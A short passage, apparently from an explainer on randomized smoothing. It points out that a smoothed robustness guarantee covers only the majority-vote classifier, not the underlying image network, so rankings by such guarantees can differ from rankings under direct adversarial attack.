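The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not the original network. A network may classify most noisy copies of an image correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to the clean image. Ranking downloaded models by their smoothed guarantees would therefore show which ones make the best majority vote under noise, and the order could differ when an attacker targets the models directly.
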